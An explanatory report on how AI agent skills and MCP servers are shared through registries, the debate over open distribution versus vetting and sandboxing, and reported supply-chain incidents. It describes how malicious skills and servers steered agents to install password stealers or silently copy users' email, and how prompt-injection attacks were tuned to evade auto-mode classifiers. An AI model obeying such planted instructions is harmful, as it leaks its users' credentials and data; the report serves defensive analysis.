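# Open-source distribution of AI agent skills and tools: effects on safety review, security and control

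## What is shared, how it reaches an agent, and who could check it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending email. The program that connects them, called the harness, runs the model, gives it tools, loads add-ons and determines which actions need the user's permission. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness for programmers. OpenClaw is a free and open-source harness that people use mainly through messaging apps.

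Agents gain new abilities from components that other people write and publish. Anyone can add a component to a registry, which is a public catalogue, or install one from it. Open-source software has long spread this way, but agents now also read a component's text and act on it, often with access to their user's files, passwords and network connection.

The most common component is the skill, a folder with a text file of instructions (SKILL.md) and optional scripts. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented the standard as a replacement for the separate connector each data source had needed, and came with ready-made servers for systems including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Under the protocol's specification, a server can run as a process on the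 user's own machine or as a remote service. A plugin is a bundle that, in Claude Code, can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are actions the harness takes automatically at events such as a file edit.

### The parts of a skill

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires only SKILL.md, with two fields at its top: a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. Below them the publisher writes instructions in whatever form they like. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a guide for developers, uses a harmless example, a skill for handling PDF files:

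```
pdf-processing/
    SKILL.md          instructions
    FORMS.md          how to fill in forms
    REFERENCE.md      technical detail
    scripts/
        fill_form.py  a small program
```

The agent reads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness shows the model only the skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the user then asks for a summary of a PDF, the request matches the description, so the agent reads the full instructions in SKILL.md, which the specification advises keeping under 5,000 tokens. The agent would read FORMS.md only if the user wanted a form filled in, and it could then also run fill_form.py.

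When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the model's context, which is the text the model has available to read. Anthropic presents this as an efficiency, and it is one, because even a long program takes up no space in the context. But the model does not ordinarily read the code it runs, so even a model that is good at spotting malicious code cannot use that skill here.

### From publisher to user

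To share the PDF skill, its author would put the folder in a public code repository, usually on GitHub, or upload it to a registry. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, is a hosting registry, which stores the files itself. Skills.sh is an indexing registry, which only points to files kept elsewhere, so its entries can become outdated. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected skills from several registries and found 21,800 index entries whose files were no longer in the repositories.

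A user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the harness looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the installed skill as working inside the agent's existing session, with the command line, files, network access and credentials that the agent already holds. Installation grants no new privileges, but it lets the skill direct an agent that already has many. With ClawHub, a command-line tool does the copying, and OpenClaw picks up the new folder in the next session.

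What a skill can access depends on where it runs. Through Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, skills run in an isolated container with no network access. In Claude Code, the same skill has as much network access as any other program on the user's computer. So nobody can judge how dangerous a skill is without knowing the harness and its settings.

A text file can act like a program because the agent carries out its instructions. If SKILL.md tells the agent in plain English to open a file and send its contents somewhere, an agent with a command line can do so without a script. Most skills contain no scripts. Holzbauer and colleagues found them in only 12 to 16 percent of the skills from Skills.sh, GitHub and the SkillsDirectory registry, though in 44 percent of those on ClawHub. A check that reads only code would therefore have nothing to examine in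 most skills. According to Anthropic, a SKILL.md file in Claude Code can also contain shell commands that the harness itself runs before the model sees the text. The harness first checks these commands against the user's permission rules, and an administrator can switch the feature off.

### The approval gap

A supply-chain attack harms users through a component they chose to install, whether its publisher meant harm from the start or someone altered it later. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as hidden orders in a web page, that the agent follows as an instruction against its user's wishes. Skills make the two harder to separate because they exist to give the agent instructions, so a malicious skill does not have to disguise its orders. A skill published in good faith can also expose the agent to prompt injection if it fetches outside pages that contain it, and Anthropic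 warns developers about such skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that malicious campaigns had reached ClawHub by February 2026.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. A user accepts the whole folder at once, and nothing obliges the publisher to list what the skill will access or change. The paper's diagram of a typical skill includes a permissions field, but the official specification has none. The closest is an optional, experimental field named allowed-tools, which lists tools the agent may use without asking but does not stop it from using others.

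Few publishers fill in the field that pre-approves tools. Pandey and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the scanner they used, examined 6,309 listings from two registries between July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 listings whose header their software could read, 770 pre-approved at least one tool. The field has no way to describe passwords or access keys, which are probably what a cautious user would most like to know about.

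In Claude Code, as of autumn 2026, a skill's pre-approval of tools lasts only for the turn in which the agent invokes the skill, and the user's own rules still cover every tool the skill does not list. Liu, Wang and colleagues' claim that an approved skill keeps its permissions indefinitely, with no further prompts, is therefore too strong for that product. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that a skill can still grant itself broad tool access, and Claude Code honours the grant even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Prompts also offer little protection if people approve them without reading.

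Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have a similar problem. According to a proposal to amend the protocol, "one-click" installation can run commands on the user's machine that the user never sees.

A component may change after a user approves it. A self-contained skill, once copied, stays the same until someone updates it, but many skills are not self-contained. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues examined, 2,871 listings relied on outside software, and 2,830 of those did not fix the version of at least one such dependency, so what the agent fetches can change even if the skill does not. Remote MCP servers can change even more easily. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator can change how a remote server describes its tools without the user doing anything, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update.

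Someone else can also take over a skill's source repository before anyone copies the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over while registries still pointed to them. These repositories affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### Comparison with browser extensions and code packages

People have long installed software add-ons written by strangers. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared skills and MCP servers with older systems, including browser extensions and npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Their ratings are as of the end of 2025.

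| Component | Code execution | When it loads | Vetting | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | In a sandbox | During use | Moderate | None |
| npm package | Full access | At installation | Minimal | None |
| MCP server | Full access | During use | Minimal | Varies |
| Skill | Full access | During use | Minimal | High |

By this rating, a skill combines the weak isolation of an npm package with the on-demand loading of a browser extension, and the agent decides when to use it. The table's "full access" is accurate for a skill in Claude Code but not for the same skill in a container without a network. It also fits an MCP server on the user's own machine better than a remote one, whose code runs on someone else's computer. A remote server poses a separate risk because it receives whatever the agent sends it. The "minimal" rating for vetting is out of date, since ClawHub, Skills.sh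 and SkillsDirectory now all scan what they list.

The comparison with older permission systems is better supported. Phones and browsers block apps and extensions from using permissions they did not request, and studies of those systems found that developers habitually asked for more than they needed. Pandey and colleagues found the opposite with skills. Of the 770 listings that declared any tools, 457 understated what the folder could do. They attribute this to the lack of enforcement, since a skill can use tools it does not list and its publisher therefore loses little by omitting them.

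According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who targets ordinary software usually has to find and exploit a flaw before the software does anything harmful, whereas a malicious skill can skip that step because it starts with the user's privileges.

### How fast the supply grew

Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024. Anthropic added skills to Claude Code in October 2025, and on 18 December it announced in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that the skills format was now an open standard. OpenAI's and Google's coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, also support the format. The protocol and the skills format are now projects of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 under another name and got its current name at the end of January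 2026. By 9 March, ClawHub listed 18,412 skills.

In December 2025 Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 15,082 skills from skillsmp.com, an indexing registry. A month later Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 73,193 from the same site, nearly five times as many. By March 2026 Holzbauer and colleagues had collected 238,180 unique skills, but that figure is not directly comparable with the earlier two because it combines ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and a search of GitHub, and excludes skillsmp.com. The GitHub search added 91,583 skills beyond those from the three registries.

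Even the fivefold jump is hard to attribute to people writing more skills. Skillsmp.com builds its catalogue by crawling public repositories, so its count may also rise when the crawler finds skills that already existed. The other registry in both studies, skills.rest, fell from 27,365 to 25,187 over the same month. The supply of skills certainly grew fast in those months, but the exact rate is unknown.

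### Who could check a component

Model review is the testing a developer does before releasing a model, both for dangerous abilities and for how the model behaves under attack. Component review is the checking of a shared skill, server or plugin before or after its publication. Neither review checks what the other does. Any harm comes from a model and a skill in combination, but a developer cannot test a model against skills that others have yet to write, and a registry's operators do not know which model will follow a skill they examine, since the format works across several companies' products.

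Publishers are the first people who could check a component. They know what they meant it to do and can catch honest mistakes if they are careful, but not all are. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials left inside published skills. A malicious publisher writes both the code and its description, so the description may hide what the code does.

The registry is the next place where the component can be checked. A registry that hosts files can refuse or delete them, while one that only indexes repositories can remove its link but not the repository itself. When Liu, Chen and colleagues did their crawl in January 2026, no AI vendor ran an official central registry, and neither of the two community registries they studied enforced any vetting.

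The harness maker usually has no part in publishing a skill, but it controls which actions need the user's approval, what the skill can reach, and whether embedded commands run at all. Anthropic also offers some organisations a scan of the skills their members upload to its claude.ai app, but the scan does not cover skills uploaded through the API.

Deployers, the people or organisations that run the agent, get most of the advice. OpenClaw tells them to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Anthropic tells them to review every file in the folder, including images, and to use only skills they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic. Taken literally, that last instruction rules out installing anything from a public registry. Few people probably follow it, and a user who installs a skill to avoid learning about PDF libraries is unlikely to audit the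 skill.

Outside researchers have no formal role and can examine only public skills, not those that companies share internally. Even so, after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 157 skills they had confirmed as malicious, the registries removed all of them, though anyone could have installed them before then. Pandey and colleagues had not yet told either registry about the listings they flagged when they wrote their paper, because people were still checking the scanner's verdicts.

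## The arguments for open distribution, for gatekeepers and for limiting what agents may do

Publishers, registries, harness makers and deployers could each check a component, and people disagree about which of them should. Advocates of open distribution think openness is itself a protection, because anyone can inspect, repair or replace what is public. Others want registries to vet components and verify who publishes them. Many security engineers expect any review to miss something and would rather limit what an agent can do. Free-software and civil-liberties groups warn that whoever approves software can use that power against rivals and users. These views are partly compatible, and some of the people discussed below hold two of them.

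### Anyone can look, and anyone can fix

The case for openness is older than AI agents. The programmer Eric Raymond gave its best-known form in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, where he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux operating system. Torvalds wanted to amend it because, in his experience, one person finds a problem and someone else understands it, and finding it is harder.

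Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a more recent case for openness. The company runs the main public site for open AI models, so it has a commercial interest in that case. The paper divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the fix. Different people can do each of these in an open project, while closed software depends on its vendor for all four because nobody else can see or change the code. Keeping code secret also protects software less than it used to, since AI tools increasingly help attackers work out what a compiled program does.

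Much of this applies to skills, because a user who finds a dangerous line in a SKILL.md file can delete it or publish a corrected copy without asking anyone. The same reasoning fits poorly with a remote MCP server, because outsiders cannot see its code.

The security benefits of publishing code depend on someone examining it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, pointed out that publishing code makes it available for evaluation but doesn't mean anyone has evaluated it. He wrote that many good engineers had studied the security code in Linux, but that he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever examined.

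### The record of "many eyes"

For honest mistakes, the evidence supports Torvalds's amendment. Schneier cites a GitHub study of six package ecosystems in which flaws went undetected for more than four years on average. Once someone disclosed a flaw, a fix usually followed in just over a month.

The most famous failure is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on most web servers, that came to light in 2014. *Open-Source Security*, a set of university course notes, links it to the modest resources of the group that maintained OpenSSL. In Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*, Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation conceded that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking", but argued that openness at least permits a collective response. The foundation set up a programme to support important projects like OpenSSL.

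Malicious code is a harder test because its author is trying to hide it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) gathered malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 on npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python) and RubyGems (its counterpart for Ruby). They had been available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. The longest-lived, at 1,216 days, was a new version of an abandoned npm package. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and went unnoticed for even longer, from March 2021 to November 2024, by which time it had been downloaded 37,100 times. Averages like these probably understate how long malicious packages go undetected, since they leave out those nobody has found yet.

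One reason for the delays is that attention is spread thinly. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) counted 58.7 percent of npm packages and 44.3 percent of maintainers as inactive, though some small packages may need no updates. Skills look at least as scattered. The listings that Pandey and colleagues sampled came from 2,392 publishers, with a median of one listing per publisher. A skill with one author and no other contributors has no community to inspect it.

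Outsiders do find malicious code, however. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor planted by a contributor using the name Jia Tan while investigating why a test version of the Debian operating system had slowed down. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes a deliberate search, in which a team combined automated rules with manual labelling and found 339 malicious packages nobody had reported. The registries removed 278 of them, but three of those had already passed 100,000 downloads. PyPI removed all 7 of its packages, while npm had removed only 19 of 41.

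So the record supports a narrower claim than Raymond's. Open code lets a motivated person find a problem without anyone's permission, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look. The best argument for openness today is that searching takes much less human effort than it used to. A language model can read every skill in a registry, which no group of volunteers would do, and anyone can run one on public files.

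### Registries as gatekeepers

In *From magic to malware*, a post on the blog of the password-manager company 1Password, Jason Meller (2026) argued that registries should accept a larger role. He told them, "You are operating an app store," and, "Assume it will be abused." While browsing ClawHub, he had found that its most-downloaded skill at the time led users to password-stealing software.

He argues that registries must check skills because users will not. People do not expect a text file to be dangerous, they follow setup steps quickly, and they take a high download count as a sign of legitimacy. He asks registries to scan for suspicious installation steps, show where a skill came from, build up publisher reputations and review the top-ranked skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues go further and call for mandatory vetting. Checking at the registry saves effort, because one competent check serves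 everyone who installs the component afterwards.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier format, had such a gate. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), OpenAI's plugin store put each submission through automated and human checks. Developers also had to write a formal description of their interface and run a server. Skills take less effort to publish and are checked less.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence that users do not read what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This evidence is indirect, because approving a command in the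 middle of a task differs from choosing a skill, and the testers were not risking their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic replacement for these prompts. Still, people who approve a single dangerous command seem unlikely to read a whole skill folder carefully.

Verifying publishers is a second kind of gate. The largest current example is in phone apps, where Google is linking Android apps to verified identities. According to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement*, this should make malicious apps harder to distribute. An attacker who loses a verified account cannot simply open another under an invented name. Google's *Android developer verification* gives 30 September 2026 as the starting date in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with worldwide expansion in 2027 and beyond.

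The case for gatekeeping depends most on reviewers recognising harm, and evidence from the Chrome Web Store suggests that this is uncertain. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) found that 86 percent of the rule-breaking browser extensions it studied were extremely similar to items the store had already vetted, and that removal took months or even years. Identity checks also have limits, because a verified name mainly deters malicious authors. Liu, Wang and colleagues distinguish these authors from attackers who take over a good publisher's account and from careless developers.

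Defenders of review can answer that it need not be perfect to be worthwhile, and that a store could address the problem in the Chrome result by comparing each submission with what it has already removed. A stronger argument from the same study is that antivirus engines detected only 1 percent of the extensions the store had flagged as malware, so its moderators were catching extensions that outside tools missed. When OpenClaw announced automatic scans of its ClawHub registry, it warned users that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe.

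### Limiting what the agent can do

If review will always miss something, the remaining protection is to limit the harm a missed component can do. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the text before it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

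Designers should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes steer the model, and rely on ordinary software limits that hold whatever the model outputs. David C favours a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly to skills, an agent following a stranger's skill would get only the access its user would give the stranger.

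In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists three capabilities that no agent should have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The PDF skill described earlier needs to read a document but doesn't need network access. Without that access, a malicious version could still ruin the document but could not send it out.

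Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, also gives a reason to doubt registry review. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A server that reads private files and another that fetches web pages could each pass review, yet together complete the dangerous set. He also distrusts products advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security.

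The technical premise has weakened somewhat since he wrote. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. But the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapts to the newer ones might do better. The result is also weak evidence about malicious skills, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

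A more practical difficulty is that people do not keep permissions narrow. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Publishers can be as careless. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites an audit of 263 risky skills in which harmless utilities requested full administrator access. The auditors chose skills for their risk, so the audit cannot show how common such requests are.

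Strict limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation "safe but high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability. The Record, a security news site, noted that the proposer of one fix David C mentioned admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

One response is to have the harness set the limits instead of users. Auto mode partly does this. It ignores users' rules that are broad enough to let any code run, and it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study where human testers refused 13.6 percent. But auto mode is a classifier, so its detection is imperfect, which is what Willison objects to. Even after improvements, it missed 7 percent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. A container without network access is a firmer limit and requires nothing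 from the user, but skills that need the internet can't work in it.

### What gatekeeping costs

Google's plan also prompted the fullest recent argument against gatekeepers. Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026) is an open letter from 54 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Free Software Foundation. The signatories object first to the plan's reach, since developers must register with Google, pay a fee and show government identification even if they distribute their apps outside Google's store. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the rule covers stores run by Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers. By one count, it would eventually apply to more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China.

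The signatories argue that the burden falls hardest on volunteers, activists who need anonymity and developers in countries under sanctions. They also say registration would show Google what its competitors are building and let it disable any app for any reason. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) adds that Google could delete apps already on people's phones.

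The stakes may be higher for AI agents. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that people will eventually do most of what they now do online through an agent. A company that controls the agent could favour its own products, learn a great deal about its users and block actions it disapproves of. Users would find it harder to leave as the agent learned more about them over the years. The paper proposes agents that users control, supported by open models and common standards. It does not discuss skill registries, but the same concern applies to them. If a company alone decided which skills its agent could load, it might refuse one that compares prices at competing shops.

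Gatekeeping can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model because the safeguards on American ones hampered its investigation. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that those who draw up lists of approved users cannot know who will be attacked next. Both examples concern access to models, but gatekeeping could similarly restrict skills for security testing, which resemble attack tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4 percent of these skills, though they say the figure includes legitimate functions as well as real flaws.

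The open letter is least persuasive where it claims that Android's existing safeguards are enough. Android isolates each app and makes it ask for permissions. A skill in Claude Code has no such separation from the agent that runs it, so even if the claim is right for phones, it may not hold for skills. Kapoor and colleagues more candidly accept that a decentralised system would be riskier. They propose giving agents credentials and having clearinghouses police transactions between agents, but whoever issues the credentials could become a gatekeeper. They reply that a clearinghouse would do only one limited job, while a platform gets its power from combining many.

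A gatekeeper can also leave users a way around its restrictions. Google will still let people install unregistered apps through a more laborious process. ClawHub announced that it would block skills its scanner judged malicious but leave suspicious ones available with a warning.

### What delisting leaves behind

When a registry delists a component, people can no longer install it from there, but copies elsewhere survive. Copies of code packages have shown that they can last a long time. Many registries have mirrors, which are servers that hold copies of the whole catalogue. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on mirrors around the world. PyPI does not formally notify mirrors when it removes a package, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024). The paper describes a search that found more than 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors, including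 those of Tencent and Tsinghua University. Users had downloaded one of these packages from mirrors more than 600 times before the search found it.

Infected copies also remain inside other software. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* describes an npm package whose developers had bundled their own copy of another package, so it still contained an infected version after the infection was publicly known.

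Users cannot count on a good component remaining available, nor can defenders assume that a bad one will disappear. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 23 mirrors and other sources for known malicious packages. It obtained 9,141 of them, but only the names and versions of another 14,589.

Installed skills are also copies, so a self-contained skill still works if its publisher disappears. A hosted service, such as a remote MCP server, is different because its owner can repair it or switch it off for everyone at once. The owner can also withdraw a useful tool, leaving users with no copy to fall back on. Removing a skill or a service doesn't recover passwords that an attacker has already taken.

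Anyone who could remotely delete malicious skills from users' machines would solve much of this problem, but would also have the power that the Android letter's signatories fear.

### Predictions that separate the positions

If public inspection works, malicious components should be rarest among the most popular ones, which have the most potential readers, and should be removed sooner as a registry matures. Meller's finding that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill was malicious counts against this, though it is a single case from the registry's first months. Advocates of openness should also expect outsiders to be the first to find malicious components, while advocates of gatekeeping should expect the registry to find them first, preferably before anyone has installed them.

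If mandatory vetting works as its supporters claim, registries that require it should also have far fewer confirmed malicious components than similar registries that do not. These counts can mislead, because a registry with no known malware may be either clean or unexamined. Submitting samples of known malware to a registry's review is a fairer test.

Advocates of narrow permissions instead predict that malicious components will keep passing review, and that the damage will depend more on the harness and its settings than on the registry a component came from. They expect the same skill to do serious harm when the agent has full access to a laptop, but little when it runs in a container. If a registry's review kept out nearly all malicious components for several years, the case for burdensome isolation would be weaker.

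Critics of gatekeepers expect them to reject some components for reasons that have little to do with security, such as because a competitor made them or because the publisher cannot show identification. If a registry published its refusals, with the reasons and the results of appeals, outsiders could check whether this happens.

Even if formats and registries stay open, a few harness makers could hold control by deciding which catalogue appears by default and what each component may do. Some economists argue that open protocols leave platform power intact in this way. The claim that openness spreads control can be tested by tracking the share of installations that come through a harness maker's own catalogue, and whether components missing from that catalogue still find users.

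## Reported incidents with malicious and insecure components

Shared components have endangered users in at least four ways. In impersonation, an attacker passes a component off as someone else's work, or as a useful tool when its purpose is theft. In later alteration, an attacker publishes a harmless component and adds the harmful part once people have begun to install it. In a takeover, an attacker gains access to a genuine publisher's account or keys and publishes under their name. The fourth is negligence, where honest publishers leave flaws in their own software. Some attacks combine these.

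| Component | Dates | Route to harm | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Harmful from 17 September 2025 | Impersonation, later alteration | A security company |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Harmful from 11 July to 2 August 2026 | Impersonation, later alteration | A security company |
| ClawHub campaign | Began 27 January 2026 | Impersonation | Security companies |
| Five later ClawHub skills | February to May 2026 | Mainly impersonation | A security company |
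| Postman's MCP server | Harmful on 23 and 24 November 2025 | Takeover | Its publisher |
| mcp-remote | Flaw disclosed 9 July 2025 | Negligence | A security company |

### An email tool that copied its users' mail

Postmark, an email delivery service for businesses, offers an MCP server that lets agents send email. In September 2025 the server was available on GitHub, but Postmark had not published it on npm. Someone else copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp, on 15 September according to The Hacker News. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's publisher.

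The security company Koi found the line after its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. An agent had little chance of noticing, because the line was in the server's code, which the model does not read, and each email still went out normally.

Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week, while The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total. Both figures can be right, because one week could account for nearly all the downloads the package ever had. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) shows that it was already in a public database of malicious software by 26 September, so Koi's figure was not a steady weekly rate. The 15 harmless versions also covered only a short period. Koi warned of tools that stay legitimate for months before turning malicious, but this package turned after two days.

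Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. That estimate is probably too high. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry's download figures include downloads by mirrors, automated build systems and robots that fetch every package for analysis. The security company Tenable later measured this traffic by publishing test packages, and its *Download pumping* reports that each new version typically draws 100 to 150 automated downloads. At that rate, 16 versions would attract at least 1,600 downloads without any human users. The rate may have been lower in 2025, and some people surely did install the package, but neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation.

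When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations but did not remove existing ones, so Postmark told users to remove the package themselves, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email. Koi says the publisher had used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. If so, checking his identity would not have blocked the package.

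### Copied skills that turned malicious after six days

A similar attack on skills came to light in August 2026. It targeted Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the attack to 2 July, when someone set up a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on Skills.sh and were still identical to the originals.

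On 11 July the attacker changed the skills' setup guide to make agents download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. Because Skills.sh only links to files on GitHub, the skills kept their listings and install counts when the files changed.

The main file of each skill, SKILL.md, still described a legitimate task. An agent would open the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills referred to the guide through another skill. Someone who read only SKILL.md would have missed the attack.

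The copied skills were already listed as trending on Skills.sh the day they turned malicious. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, noticed them late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills for a conference talk. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing about them. By then the malicious versions had been available for three weeks.

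The same attacker also put two Python packages on PyPI that month, carrying much the same password stealer. An outside researcher and Amazon's automated scanner caught the first in under two hours, and the same researcher reported the second within an hour. Because the attacker and the aim were the same in both places, the comparison suggests that defenders were watching PyPI far more closely than Skills.sh. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the PyPI packages contained the stealer itself, while the skills only contained instructions for an agent on where to fetch it, which may be harder for a scanner to recognise. Despite the early detection, both PyPI packages recorded some downloads until 26 July.

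Zenity Labs reported more than 1.7 million installs for the copied skills. This total is the sum of installations for every skill in the family, not the number of people who installed them. Several skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, as would be expected if the same users or automated systems had installed the whole set and Skills.sh had counted them several times. The total also includes installations from before 11 July. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many people the attack affected.

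Another campaign on Skills.sh continued after its first takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who had been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July. The original account was gone by 26 November, but the company AIR Security still found the malicious files in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of a repository, often with one click. The attacker had used a stolen access key to alter another 20 that belonged to real developers, so the campaign combined impersonation with takeover.

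### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

In January 2026, attackers uploaded skills to ClawHub that were malicious from the first version, without first building up trust. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills in the registry and judged 341 malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the Koi researcher who had set it up checked every finding. He attributed 335 of the 341 to what appeared to be one campaign, because they used nearly identical methods.

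The skills supposedly tracked cryptocurrency wallets, summarised YouTube videos, connected to Google's office software or kept other skills up to date. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which stole passwords. On Macs, this program was Atomic Stealer, which also takes browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

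The campaign relied on deceiving people at least as much as on misleading agents. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, suggests that the deception worked even on people with technical skills because users of AI tools are used to complicated installations, so one more required program did not seem strange. The report also describes instructions of 500 to 700 lines, probably AI-written, that made the skills look professional.

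The six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two contained working code for searching a betting market, with a hidden section that gave the attacker control of the computer. One was presented as a weather tool but sent out the file where OpenClaw keeps its access keys. The other three directed users to install a fake login program.

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Koi made the attack public on 1 February, and OpenClaw's community announced two days later that it had removed the skills by hand. However, 60 malicious skills were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them.

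Later reports gave much higher totals than Koi's 341.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 that Koi audited |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's whole history, including deleted ones, by Antiy CERT's count |
| 16 February | 824 | Koi's findings after the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

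The three totals do not form a trend, since the largest is not the latest. Antiy CERT searched the registry's history, so its count includes skills that were no longer listed. Koi kept scanning the catalogue as it grew and found the campaign in new categories, such as PDF tools and fake security scanners. Dividing Antiy CERT's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would also be a mistake, because most of the malicious skills were no longer among them.

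These totals don't show how many attackers there were. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 414 skills published between 27 January and 2 February and found that all of them depended on the same server. This supports Koi's view that a single group was behind most of the campaign.

Counts of malicious skills also depend on the definition used. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged only 49 likely to be malicious. Its count may differ from those of other audits partly because they covered different days, since hundreds of skills can appear in one weekend. But its list also includes a skill for manipulating online votes through multiple accounts. This skill does what its user wants and harms other people, so it is not a supply-chain attack in the usual sense.

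### Five skills that stayed available

ClawHub began scanning skills automatically after the February reports. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

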